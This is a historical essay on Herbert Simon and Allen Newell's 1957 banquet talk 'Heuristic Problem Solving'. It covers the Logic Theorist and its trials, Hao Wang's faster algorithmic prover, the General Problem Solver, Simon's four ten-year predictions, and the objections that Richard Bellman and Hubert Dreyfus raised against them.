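# Simon and Newell's 1957 Talk "Heuristic Problem Solving"

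## The programs behind the talk, up to November 1957

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, told the audience at the Operations Research Society of America's banquet in Pittsburgh that machines could already think, learn and create. He also said that computers were ready for problems too poorly structured for the mathematical methods the society's members used. Simon had prepared the address with Allen Newell, of Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force. The journal *Operations Research* published it early in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

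### Operations research, algorithms and heuristics

Operations research uses mathematics and scientific method to improve decisions in armed forces, firms and governments. It grew up around the Second World War, when British and American scientists advised commanders on matters such as the use of radar and the best size for a convoy. By the mid-1950s many of its practitioners worked for industry. They usually wrote a decision as equations, with variables for costs, stocks and capacities and a quantity the manager wanted to maximise or minimise, then used a standard calculation to find the best values. The best known of these calculations was linear programming, which oil companies used to plan the blending of petrol. Simon had done such work himself, devising rules with colleagues at Carnegie for how much a factory should produce and how many people it should employ from month to month.

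As the talk uses the word, an algorithm is a systematic procedure that is sure to solve every problem of a given kind. Propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by "not", "or" and "implies", has a simple one. You can find out whether a formula is always true by checking it for every combination of true and false for its letters. A formula with three letters has eight combinations, and one with twenty has more than a million. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that cuts down the search for a solution but does not guarantee one. An example is "Look for a similar problem that you have already solved", which often saves a great deal of work but sometimes doesn't help.

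### Simon, Newell and Shaw

Simon came to heuristics from the study of organisations. Before he worked with computers, he studied how scarce information and limited powers of calculation constrain human decision-makers, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. He held that people, short of time and knowledge, look for a good-enough choice, whereas economists commonly assumed that people survey every option and take the best. Simon's view, now known as bounded rationality, did not explain how people look for a good-enough choice. By 1954, Pamela McCorduck writes in *This Could Be Important*, Simon thought the best way to find out was to simulate the process on a computer.

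Newell had learned about heuristics from the mathematician George Pólya, who wrote *How to Solve It*. As a physics student at Stanford, Newell took every class that Pólya taught there, according to Laird and Rosenbloom's *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992). At RAND he worked on a simulated air-defence station, where crews practised tracking aircraft, and wrote a program that printed maps out of ordinary letters and punctuation marks. Simon, then a consultant to RAND, saw the printer at work and concluded that a machine that could handle symbols for places could handle other symbols too, and perhaps imitate thinking. The third member of the team, J. C. Shaw, was a RAND programmer. His name is not on the talk, but Simon and Newell acknowledged a particular debt to him in a later survey of the research.

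Newell started a chess program after hearing a talk on pattern recognition by Oliver Selfridge in 1954, and Simon and Shaw joined him. In October 1955 they decided to try geometry, but soon switched to symbolic logic, which did not require them to simulate diagrams and eyesight. Moews and Shrager (2026) give this account in *Executable Archaeology*. They have rebuilt and run two early versions of the resulting logic program.

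### How the Logic Theorist worked

That program was the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in propositional logic. Some regard it as the first artificial intelligence program, although Arthur Samuel's checkers player was a couple of years older, as Shrager (2026), in an earlier paper also called *Executable Archaeology*, points out. Its problems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had set out to derive mathematics from logic. It started with five axioms:

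- (p or p) implies p
- q implies (p or q)
- (p or q) implies (q or p)
- (p or (q or r)) implies (q or (p or r))
- (q implies r) implies ((p or q) implies (p or r))

It also had a definition, by which "p implies q" is another way of writing "not-p or q".

A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or a consequence of statements before it. The rules of logic determine which steps are legal but not which are useful, and there are far too many legal sequences to try them all. The Logic Theorist therefore started from the statement to be proved and worked backwards towards an axiom or an earlier theorem.

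The Logic Theorist first tried substitution, checking whether it could turn an axiom or known theorem into the goal by replacing letters with other expressions. If that failed, it tried detachment. To prove B, it looked in its list of theorems for one of the form "A implies B"; proving A would then be enough, so A became a new problem. It tried chaining last, on goals of the form "a implies c". If the list contained "a implies b", it was enough to prove "b implies c" (forward chaining); if the list contained "b implies c", it was enough to prove "a implies b" (backward chaining). The program added each new problem to a list of problems and could apply all its methods to that problem in turn.

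Proving Theorem 2.01 of *Principia* takes only substitution and the definition of implication. The theorem is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which means that a statement is false if it implies its own denial.

1. Take the first axiom, "(p or p) implies p".
2. Put "not-p" for p throughout. This gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p".
3. By the definition, "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p". Rewriting the left side gives "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which is the theorem.

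The goal ends in "not-p" where the axiom ends in "p", so the program only needs to consider substituting "not-p" for "p". When Shrager ran a 1963 version of the program on this theorem, it found the proof after two attempts at substitution.

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, gave an example in which the program made a false start. The goal was to prove "p implies p". Substitution failed. Detachment turned up a theorem from which the goal would follow if the program could prove p, which is hopeless, since p may be any statement. Later in the search the program tried chaining. It already had "p implies (p or p)", so it needed only "(p or p) implies p", which is the first axiom.

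The program used another heuristic to choose which theorems to try. It described each expression roughly by counting its levels, its distinct letters and the places those letters filled. It then tried substitution only in theorems whose description resembled the goal's, which was about one theorem in ten. This meant it could miss a useful theorem whose description was too different.

Nobody could know in advance how many subproblems a search would produce, so the program needed memory that could grow and shrink as it ran. To provide this, the team wrote the Information Processing Languages, a series of programming languages that stored everything in linked lists. John McCarthy later used the idea in Lisp, which was the main language of artificial intelligence for decades.

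### The trials

People ran the Logic Theorist by hand before a computer did. In January 1956 Simon gathered his wife, their three children and some graduate students, gave each a card with one part of the program, and had them carry it out together. By May, Newell and Simon were reporting that these hand runs suggested the program would prove the theorems of chapter 2 of *Principia*. The program produced its first machine proof in August 1956 on JOHNNIAC, RAND's computer, which performed about 15,000 operations a second.

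In the main trial, the team gave the program the first 52 theorems of that chapter, in the book's order, and it proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took between 15 and 45. The team published the results in February 1957, in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine*. Most of the 14 failures came when the program ran out of time or memory, but the team knew of one theorem that the program could never prove with its existing methods.

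Accounts differ on how much help the program received. Newell and colleagues wrote that it stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. Moews and Shrager, following the 1957 paper, describe a program that could use every earlier theorem in the book, proved or not, which is an easier test. The earlier theorems helped a good deal with theorem 2.12, which the program proved in about ten seconds with them in memory but failed to prove from the axioms alone. When the team gave it the axioms and theorem 2.03 as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Having more theorems could also slow the program down. It took 45 minutes to prove theorem 2.48 with all the earlier theorems available, because it explored so many dead ends, and about 15 minutes with only the axioms and theorem 2.16.

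The reconstruction lets us check the claims from the hand runs. Moews repaired some bugs and ran the program as its inventors had published it in 1956, when no computer could yet execute it. It proved 40 of the 52 theorems, with a limit of 50 substitution attempts per theorem. So the 38 is believable, and the forecast of May 1956 was too hopeful, but not by much. The published program could report that a proof existed but could not print it.

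The program's best-known result is not from this trial, whose 52 theorems stop at 2.64. It is a proof of theorem 2.85, "((p or q) implies (p or r)) implies (p or (q implies r))", that is shorter and more direct than the one in *Principia*. Simon sent it to Russell, who was delighted. The team also submitted it to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, but the journal rejected it. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* says the journal was unwilling to print a paper co-written by a machine. The usual explanation is that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not worth publishing. This is more plausible, because a logician had little to learn from any proof of theorem 2.85. A surviving draft of the note, with "L. T." as first author, is dated 13 January 1958, so the rejection probably came after the talk.

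### Exhaustive search and Wang's program

Newell, Shaw and Simon compared the Logic Theorist with an algorithm that generates every possible proof until it finds the right one. They estimated that this algorithm would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes. They took this as evidence that the program owed its success to heuristics like those people use, not to the speed of the computer.

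The logician Hao Wang thought the comparison was rigged. In the summer of 1958, at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, he wrote a program with no heuristics that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes. Most of that time went to reading input and printing, and the proving itself took less than half a minute. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang, 1960) reports that the Logic Theorist needed 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45, while Wang's program needed about 3 seconds. The Logic Theorist gave up on theorem 2.31 after 23 minutes, and Wang's program proved it in about 6 seconds. Wang's IBM 704 was faster than JOHNNIAC, but not nearly enough to account for these differences.

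His method removes the logical connectives one at a time. Theorem 2.45 says that "not-(p or q)" implies "not-p". In arrow form, the assumption goes on the left and the conclusion on the right. An expression that begins with "not" can lose the "not" if it moves to the other side of the arrow. Doing this to both expressions leaves p on the left and "p or q" on the right. An "or" on the right splits into its two parts, so the right side becomes p and q as separate formulas. The letter p now appears on both sides, which completes the proof. The procedure needs no search, and it must end because every step makes the problem simpler. If the original formula is not a theorem, the procedure ends in a counterexample.

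Newell, Shaw and Simon had set aside the standard algorithms because, they said, truth tables do not yield a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Wang could not see why a proof like the one above should be any less acceptable. He concluded that they had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife."

Simon replied that the aim had been to model human thought. He told Omni in 1994 that anyone who judges programs "not merely by what they can accomplish, but how they accomplish it" is doing psychology. In *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011), a discussion among logicians, one contributor likewise thought that Wang's aim was to find proofs by algorithm, while Newell and Simon's was to learn how people might find them.

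According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of Newell, he had aimed to model the mind by computer since the autumn of 1955, before the Logic Theorist existed. The program also resembled a student in depending on hints and on the order of its problems. But Newell and colleagues admitted in 1958 that they had built it to prove theorems and had not fitted it to human data, though they believed that only human-like processes would make it practicable. Their evidence that the program resembled human thinking was qualitative, and experiments with human subjects were still under way.

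The reply also does not defend the figure of thousands of years, because that was a claim about efficiency, and Wang was right about efficiency. An operations researcher wants the problem solved and has no reason to care whether the machine solves it as a person would. For that audience, the Logic Theorist showed that heuristic search could work, but in a field that turned out not to need it. Wang accepted that such methods might have a use, but thought it better to postpone them until a case arose with no efficient general algorithm, and gave number theory as an example. Simon and Newell believed that management had many such cases.

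### The General Problem Solver

The team's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), kept its problem-solving method separate from the facts of each task, so it could apply the same method to logic, puzzles and other tasks. In this method, called means-ends analysis, the program compares the present state with the goal, finds a difference, and chooses a step that reduces it. If that step is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a new goal, and the program repeats the analysis for that goal.

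Suppose the task is to turn "r and (not-p implies q)" into "(q or p) and r". The first difference is that r is on the wrong side. A rule for swapping the two sides of an "and" removes it, giving "(not-p implies q) and r". Now the left part contains "implies" where the goal has "or". A rule that converts one into the other gives "(p or q) and r". Swapping p and q then produces the goal. For another kind of task, the program uses the same method but needs a new list of differences and a table of which steps reduce each one.

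GPS seems to have been finished after the talk, although histories commonly date it to 1957. Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, a thirty-page paper that the Stanford archives date to 30 December 1958, more than a year after the Pittsburgh banquet. Means-ends analysis also seems to have come after the first Logic Theorist. Shrager at first listed it among the ideas that the Logic Theorist introduced, but in the later paper Moews and Shrager trace it to the team's studies of people proving theorems. By their account, these studies led the team to revise the program and only then to generalise the theory into GPS. They cite a RAND paper of September 1958 for the revision.

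The team's other papers fit this order. On 8 November 1957, six days before the talk, Newell and Shaw drafted a description of IPL-III, a new version of their programming language. The team used it to revise the Logic Theorist but soon abandoned it because it took up too much memory. In a 1958 *Psychological Review* paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon still described their experiments on human subjects as work in progress, and they were modifying the Logic Theorist to predict the results. The date 1957 probably refers to when the ideas behind GPS began. When Simon gave the talk in Pittsburgh, the Logic Theorist, with its 38 proofs, was the team's only tested success, and GPS was most likely a plan.

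## What Simon told the operations researchers

Simon spoke at the banquet of the society's twelfth national meeting. The next meeting, in Boston in May 1958, drew 521 registrations and 83 papers, according to *Operations Research Society of America* (1958), the society's report on it. The meeting included all-day sessions on simulation and on dynamic programming, a method for working out a series of decisions stage by stage. Much of Simon's audience probably knew computers as machines for calculation.

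In a note to the printed talk, Simon and Newell cite Genesis 27:22 as a precedent for one of them delivering their joint work: "The voice is Jacob's voice, but the hands are the hands of Esau." In that story, Jacob covers his hands with goatskin so that his blind father will mistake him for his hairy brother, Esau. The talk, subtitled *The Next Advance in Operations Research*, fills the first ten pages of the journal's volume 6. MIT Press reprinted it in 1982.

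### From pins to computers

Simon told a story from the writings of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed mechanical computers. During the French Revolution, a government committee asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony to produce new logarithmic and trigonometric tables, larger and more accurate than any before. The logarithms alone had to cover the numbers from 1 to 200,000. De Prony saw that he would not live long enough to finish, even with three or four experienced helpers. Then, outside a bookshop, he noticed Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations*. He opened it at random to the first chapter, where Smith explains that workers make far more pins when each does one small part of the job. De Prony decided to manufacture his logarithms the same way. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints this part of the talk.

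A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight people trained in analysis worked below them. At the bottom, 70 or 80 unskilled workers did millions of additions and subtractions, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. De Prony had two workshops do the same calculations separately, so each checked the other.

His technique, the method of differences, lets people build a table by addition alone. The gaps between the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 1, 3, 5 and 7, each 2 more than the last. The next gap is 9, so the next square is 16 + 9, or 25. A worker can continue like this without knowing how to square a number. Logarithms behave almost as regularly over a short stretch, so the same procedure works until the errors build up and someone has to supply new starting values.

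Babbage realised that a machine could do the additions. Simon credited him with inventing the digital computer, including the conditional transfer, an instruction that makes the machine's next step depend on its results so far. The conditional transfer was part of Babbage's later Analytical Engine, which he never completed, not the engine he first designed for making tables.

Simon had already spoken of the many professions that met in operations research, and the story gave him another example. It also gave people from "soft" fields such as economics and political science an answer to the physicists. He said that Adam Smith was the "real inventor" of the computer, though he was partly joking. Decades later he told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that the story was an excellent anecdote, adding "I hope it is true". They pointed out that he had tested the Logic Theorist in much the same way, with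 his family and students as the workers, a parallel he had never noticed.

The story does not support the rest of Simon's argument much. De Prony had shown that people could calculate without understanding what they were doing, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein think this led others to stop regarding calculation as a sign of intelligence. Babbage's machine would have replaced the workers at the bottom, but the mathematicians would still have had to choose the formulas. Simon thought computers could now do work more like that of the mathematicians.

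### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Simon defined a well-structured problem as one that people can state "explicitly and quantitatively" and then solve by "known and feasible computational techniques". The wartime work on depth charges fits this definition well, because the scientists had one number to choose, a result they could count, and probability theory to connect the two. British aircraft were attacking submarines with charges set to explode 50 or 150 feet down. The scientists found from the records that in 40 per cent of attacks the submarine was fully on the surface, and in another 10 per cent part of it was visible. Even the 50-foot charges exploded too far below such targets, while attacks on submerged submarines rarely succeeded at any setting. The scientists recommended 25 feet, and the attacks soon became more than twice as effective, according to Shuchman (1963),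 in *Scientific Decision Making in Business*.

Simon called all other problems ill-structured, and said three things can make a problem so. The important variables may be words or other symbols. He said an executive who drafts a sick-leave policy "is searching for words, not numbers". The goal may be vague, as when judging the quality of a school system or the effectiveness of a public relations department. Or there may be no practical algorithm, which he thought was true of most practical problems.

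Even an entirely numerical problem can fail in the last way. Suppose a factory has to run twenty jobs through several machines and wants to finish as early as possible. The jobs can be started in more than two billion billion different orders. A computer that checked a million orders every second would need about 77,000 years to check them all, and nobody in 1957 had a quick method that was sure to find the best schedule.

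Because the definition depends on which techniques are known and feasible, a problem can also move from one class to the other without itself changing. Planning petrol blends became a well-structured problem once people had linear programming and computers to run it on.

Simon then told his hosts that they had made little progress with ill-structured problems. Most of an executive's decisions, and most of the important ones, were closer to the ill-structured end. Managers still designed organisations by judgement and set top-level policy more often by hunch than by calculation. Operations research had done more for "the factory manager and the production-scheduling clerk" than for the vice-president and the board of directors. This was partly a criticism of his own work. INFORMS's *Brief Biography* of Simon lists a 1954 survey of methods for controlling inventories and production rates, which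 he wrote with Charles Holt for the society's journal.

The field's account of its successes largely supports Simon's view. Six years later, Shuchman, who was recommending operations research to executives, named inventory control, production scheduling, warehousing and advertising as the problems it had shed light on. Two of the nine articles on applications in his collection, on capital budgeting and on mergers, deal with matters that would normally go to a board. But Shuchman did not accept that vague goals prevented the use of operations research. Executives often told consultants that their business had too many intangibles, such as goodwill and taste, and he replied that firms had already used operations research profitably despite them.

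### The theory and the evidence for it

Simon said that while operations researchers worked on well-structured problems, "fundamental research is dissolving the mystery of how humans solve ill ...". He said researchers now had "the elements of a theory of heuristic (as contrasted with algorithmic) problem solving", which they could use to understand how people think and to make computers solve problems in the same way. He claimed that intuition, insight and learning no longer belonged only to humans, because a large, fast computer could be programmed to show them too. Conversable Economist reprints these passages at length. Simon admitted that these were very strong claims and that he could not give the detailed evidence at a banquet. He also warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

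He mentioned these:

- Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. It cleaned up an image made of dots and picked out its edges.
- The Logic Theorist found proofs in propositional logic. Simon stressed that it discovered them, since a simple algorithm would be enough to check a proof.
- A manufacturer was using a computer to design small standard electric motors, all the way from the customer's specifications to the final design.
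- One computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers". This was presumably Arthur Samuel's program at IBM, which looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach.
- Several computers knew "the rudiments of chess". A program at Los Alamos played on a board of six squares by six, and Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played on a full board.
- The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music. It picked notes at random and rejected those that broke the rules of counterpoint, which govern how melodies fit together. Simon said a competent judge had told him the result was "aesthetically interesting".

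He added that other groups were working on the translation of languages.

Bernstein's chess program shows how much a heuristic can reduce a search. A player often has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means considering about 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, positions. Bernstein's program kept only the seven most plausible moves at each turn, which reduced the number to 2,401, but it might discard the best move at the start.

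Not all of these programs used heuristics in this way. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), an attack on the field's claims, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that the Los Alamos program used none and that Samuel's did not search heuristically or try to imitate human thought. He was too strict about Samuel's checkers program, which could not follow every game to its end. It stopped early and relied on a score that might be wrong, which is a heuristic in Simon's sense, though quite unlike the methods of the Logic Theorist. The examples showed that computers could do several surprising things, but they did not show that one theory explained them all.

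Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a theory of human problem solving should predict how well someone will perform a given task, explain the processes and mechanisms involved, and predict the incidental things that happen along the way. The Logic Theorist provided an exact mechanism. Simon told the banquet audience that researchers were also using it to predict human behaviour, but those experiments were still in progress. "Elements of a theory" was therefore a fair description, but the claim that the mystery was dissolving went further than the team's results.

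### The four predictions

Simon's stated grounds for his forecasts were these programs and the speed of research. He predicted that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
2. a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
3. a digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
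4. most theories in psychology would "take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

The deadline was therefore November 1967. Only the chess prediction has a result that nobody could dispute, though it makes an exception if the rules bar computers from competing. Whether the others came true depends on what people count as an important theorem, valuable music or a statement about programs.

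The fourth prediction is the hardest to understand, especially in incomplete copies. Conversable Economist, for example, leaves out the last words, so the prediction ends at "qualitative statements". That version predicts almost nothing, because most psychological theories in 1957 were already qualitative statements. Dreyfus gives the full text. Simon meant that psychologists would write a theory of, say, how people solve puzzles as a program, run it, and compare its steps with what people did. His own team worked this way. Psychologists might also describe in words how such programs behave. Simon later compared programs to the differential equations of physics, which also state how a system changes from one moment to the next.

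The evidence for the other three was thin. The chess programs played at a beginner's level. The Logic Theorist had proved theorems that Whitehead and Russell had already chosen and proved, and it had no way to decide which new statements were worth proving. Only one person had judged the ILLIAC's music favourably. Yet in 1958, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was required to reach the necessary problem-solving power. They based this on their experience with logic and chess.

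After the predictions, Simon said the sentence that people have quoted most. He did not mean to shock anyone, he said, but "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". He said their abilities would grow quickly until, "in a visible future", they could handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". The ten-year deadline applied only to the four predictions, and a "visible future" could be much further off.

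Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* reprints the talk's closing paragraph, in which Simon returned to operations research. He said the field's tools had largely limited it to problems for which algorithms existed, but now "the way is open to deal scientifically with ill-structured problems" and so "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind".

### Thinking, learning and creating

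The evidence was strongest for learning. Selfridge and Dinneen's program used examples to get better at telling letters apart. Samuel's program could store positions it had encountered and adjust its scoring with experience, though Simon mentioned only how well it played. The Logic Theorist learned in a weaker sense, by keeping theorems to use in later proofs.

The Logic Theorist was the strongest candidate for a program that could think. It broke a goal into smaller problems, gave up on some and returned to others, which is at least part of what a student does when working on a proof. Whether this counts as thinking depends on what the word means, and the mathematician Richard Bellman soon complained that Simon had not explained his terms.

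Simon's claim that machines create had the weakest support. He could point to the ILLIAC's music and to the Logic Theorist's new proof of theorem 2.85. He put "creative" and "intuitive" in quotation marks when he described the theorem prover, but used none when he announced that there were machines that create. The team returned to the subject in *The Processes of Creative Thinking* (1959). *"What" and "Where" is design creativity*, by Liu, lists their marks of creative thinking, which include that it is unconventional, that it takes persistence, and that the problem is ill-defined at first, so part of the work is to formulate it. They did not require every mark, and a new proof has some claim to be creative just because it is new. But the Logic Theorist did not formulate its problems, because the team typed them in.

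### From theorems to the boardroom

Simon's main argument was about management, and there the trouble is that "ill-structured" covers very different problems. His three tests give these results for the problems discussed above, as they stood in November 1957:

| Problem | Variables other than numbers | Vague goal | No practical algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a depth charge | No | No | No |
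| Scheduling twenty jobs | No | No | Yes |
| Proving a theorem of *Principia* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winning at chess | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drafting a sick-leave policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judging a school system | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Proving theorems counts as ill-structured under Simon's definition. A proof consists of symbols, and the only algorithm the team had for finding one in *Principia*'s system was a hopelessly long search. Wang had a fast algorithm by the following summer, so the second reason no longer applied. Gigerenzer and Goldstein draw the line differently, calling chess well-structured because its pieces, rules and aim are fixed. *Designing as Construction of Representations* (2007) notes that Simon, by contrast, was arguing by 1973 that even chess and theorem proving were better regarded as ill-structured.

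A proof has a definite goal. The Logic Theorist could compare each new expression with its axioms and known theorems, and when one matched, it had finished. It could use the same test to identify failed attempts. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy has no such test. A generous policy may please the staff but cost too much, and a strict one may bring ill people to work. Before any program could search for the best wording, someone would have to decide how much each of these effects mattered, which is a large part of the executive's job.

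Simon's other examples don't show a program handling a vague goal by itself either. The motor designer was the only one that did commercial work, but the customer's specifications defined its goal. The ILLIAC came closest, because good music is as vague a goal as a good school. Its programmers gave it the rules of counterpoint, which a machine can check, and a person then had to decide whether the result was worth hearing.

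Simon had evidence that people use heuristics when their goals are vague. Early in his career he had studied budgeting in Milwaukee's recreation department, where he found the economists' method of maximising utility hopeless. The managers started from last year's budget and made small changes, so they never had to agree on what a playground was worth compared with a swimming class. Their heuristic dealt with the kind of problem he described to the operations researchers, but he named no program that worked on anything like it. He had shown that managers use heuristics and that programs with heuristics can prove theorems. It does not follow that such programs can do what managers do, because the managers' heuristics also have to cope with disagreement about the goal.

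None of Simon's four predictions was about management, so all of them could have come true by 1967 without showing whether a computer could do a manager's work, such as writing a decent sick-leave policy.

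## The dispute over machines that think, 1958 to 1968

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, wrote to *Operations Research* within weeks of the talk's appearance in print. He had invented dynamic programming, a method of working out decisions stage by stage. Bellman (1958), in *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, offered a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted to be a prophet with honour in his own time and country: "Never make negative predictions." This is advice on how to become famous, since a big promise gets attention at once and most of the audience has forgotten it by the time it should have been kept.

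### Bellman's objection and the reply

Bellman's more serious complaint was about the words "think", "learn" and "create". He wrote that it was "irresponsible" to apply them to machines "without a careful statement" of their meaning. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who quote the sentence, add that he thought such language spread mysticism.

Bellman did not doubt that computers could play games well. In *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play* (1964), he expected the computers of the day to find perfect play in most chess endings with kings and pawns, and probably in the whole of checkers. The usual method starts from positions where the game is over, labels each one won, lost or drawn, and works back a move at a time. It uses no rules of thumb and need not be described as thinking. Bellman was too optimistic about checkers, which researchers did not solve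 until 2007.

Simon and Newell (1958) answered in the same issue with *Reply*. They took Bellman to be calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered each charge in turn. Nobody could settle whether the predictions were incorrect until 1967. The other two charges depended largely on the disputed words, since reporting that machines think is neither irresponsible nor sensational if they do. Simon and Newell said they had given no special explanation of these words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

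Simon and Newell claimed that machines could "think" in the ordinary sense of the word, rather than using it as shorthand for searching with heuristics. Simon never gave up that claim. Decades later, he told Gigerenzer and Goldstein that he regarded the mind as a computer in more than a metaphorical sense.

The word "exactly" was too strong in 1958, whether "behavior" meant only results or also the steps that led to them. If only results counted, Hao Wang's program, which proved all 52 theorems without heuristics, was a better thinker than the Logic Theorist. Simon and Newell could hardly accept that, because they thought heuristics were what made their program resemble a person. If the steps counted too, they needed evidence that their program took the same steps as people, and their experiments on this were still unfinished.

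Bellman's demand was not entirely fair either, since people say that a child or even a dog is thinking without being able to define the word. But if you hear that a student is thinking about a proof, you know roughly what else she can do. She can probably explain what the theorem means, spot a misprint in it, and put it aside to do a crossword. The Logic Theorist could do none of these things. A listener in 1957 could not tell which of the usual expectations applied to a machine, so it was reasonable to ask Simon to specify them.

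Seymour Papert, an MIT mathematician who came to Simon's defence ten years later, saw difficulties on both sides in judging how much success at one narrow task can show. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he granted that a program that does just one thing well is at best like an idiot savant. He also warned that a critic can always ask for more, objecting first that a chess-playing machine did not learn the game and then, when a machine does learn, that it did not learn by talking to people in English.

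Success at one task seems enough to count as thinking in a modest sense. A person who finds a proof by trying, failing and trying again has thought about it, even if he is bad at everything else, and it is arbitrary to deny that a program doing the same has thought. But thinking in this sense implies no ability at other tasks. Simon needed it to, because he went straight from machines that think to machines that would handle the whole range of human problems, and Bellman's objection is strongest at that step.

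### The Newell, Shaw and Simon chess program

Much of the later argument was about a chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon presented in 1958. It ran on JOHNNIAC, like the Logic Theorist. The Chessprogramming wiki's *NSS Chess Program* includes a description of its method, which went roughly as follows:

1. The program examined the position and picked out the goals that mattered in it, such as keeping the balance of material, in order of importance.
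2. For each goal, a separate routine proposed moves that would serve it.
3. The program checked whether each proposed move was acceptable. It did not put a value on a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces, but looked further ahead until things were quiet.
4. It played a move whose value passed a set threshold. If no move did, it played the best one it had found.

The threshold is an example of Simon's bounded rationality, because the program accepted a good-enough move. The program also simplified its analysis of exchanges by counting the attackers and defenders of a square but ignoring pins. A pinned piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it, so the program might count a defender that was no use as one.

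The chess program had a poor record. In 1958 its inventors wrote that it was "not yet fully debugged" and that they could not say much about how it behaved, though they thought it good in the opening. Dreyfus says it played only five or six games, all weak. In the last official game, in October 1960, it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The Chessprogramming wiki also repeats a story that the program beat a secretary who had learned chess an hour earlier, but the story is doubtful because it says the game was played on an IBM 704.

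So few games, by a program with known bugs, are weak evidence about heuristic chess in either direction.

### Dreyfus on success and stagnation

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964. RAND published the resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965, with a note that the views were his own. It opens with Simon's announcement of machines that think and his four predictions. Dreyfus hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare the predictions with the facts. He asked whether digital computers could do what children do, such as play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns.

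He thought the field had a recurrent pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty:

| Field | Early success | Later difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion | Chess programs had hardly improved in nine years |
| Problem solving | The Logic Theorist proved 38 theorems, and GPS solved some puzzles | Newell wrote in 1962 that most problems in organising such programs remained unsolved to some extent |
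| Translation | Researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954 | Five government agencies had spent about $16 million without getting good automatic translation |
| Pattern recognition | None that came easily | No machine could read a wide variety of print, though one researcher had promised one by about 1959 |

Pattern recognition does not fit, as Dreyfus more or less admitted, because work on it was difficult from the start. The other rows describe the mid-1960s fairly, and he could point to forecasts that had already failed. Herbert Gelernter had written a program that proved theorems in geometry. In 1960 he said that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not doing so.

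Dreyfus compared the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. The comparison fits only if their methods had a limit that further work could not overcome. A few disappointing years could not show this, because slow progress can have many causes. Dreyfus needed a separate argument that some human abilities were beyond any program.

### The abilities Dreyfus thought nobody could program

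Dreyfus started from a transcript that Simon had used as evidence for heuristics. A chess player, thinking aloud, says he notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and then works through what he might do about it. Dreyfus called the second part "counting out" and agreed that a computer could do it. But he doubted that the player had found the rook by checking the pieces one after another. He thought cues from all over the board had drawn the player's attention there while staying at the edge of his awareness, which Dreyfus called fringe consciousness.

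A second ability was telling the essential from the inessential. One version of Newell, Shaw and Simon's problem solver planned a proof in outline before filling in the details, ignoring small changes such as swapping the two sides of an "or". But the programmers had decided beforehand that eight of its twelve rules were essential and four were not. Dreyfus thought they had supplied the insight themselves and left the searching to the program.

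Dreyfus took his main example of the third ability, tolerance of ambiguity, from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an expert on machine translation. In a story about a boy who has lost his toy box, readers know at once that "The box was in the pen" refers to a playpen, because a toy box does not fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought that no program could reach this conclusion, and that giving a computer an encyclopedia of everything people know was a fantasy. Dreyfus added that even with such an encyclopedia, neither a person nor a machine could search it in time.

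These observations led to an argument about ill-structured problems, which bears directly on Simon's talk. Almost any fact could matter to a bet on a horse race, including whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A machine that checked every fact would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss what an intelligent person would see. A program also needs its goal at the start, but people, Dreyfus wrote, often begin with a vague sense that something is wrong and find out what they want only as they work on the problem.

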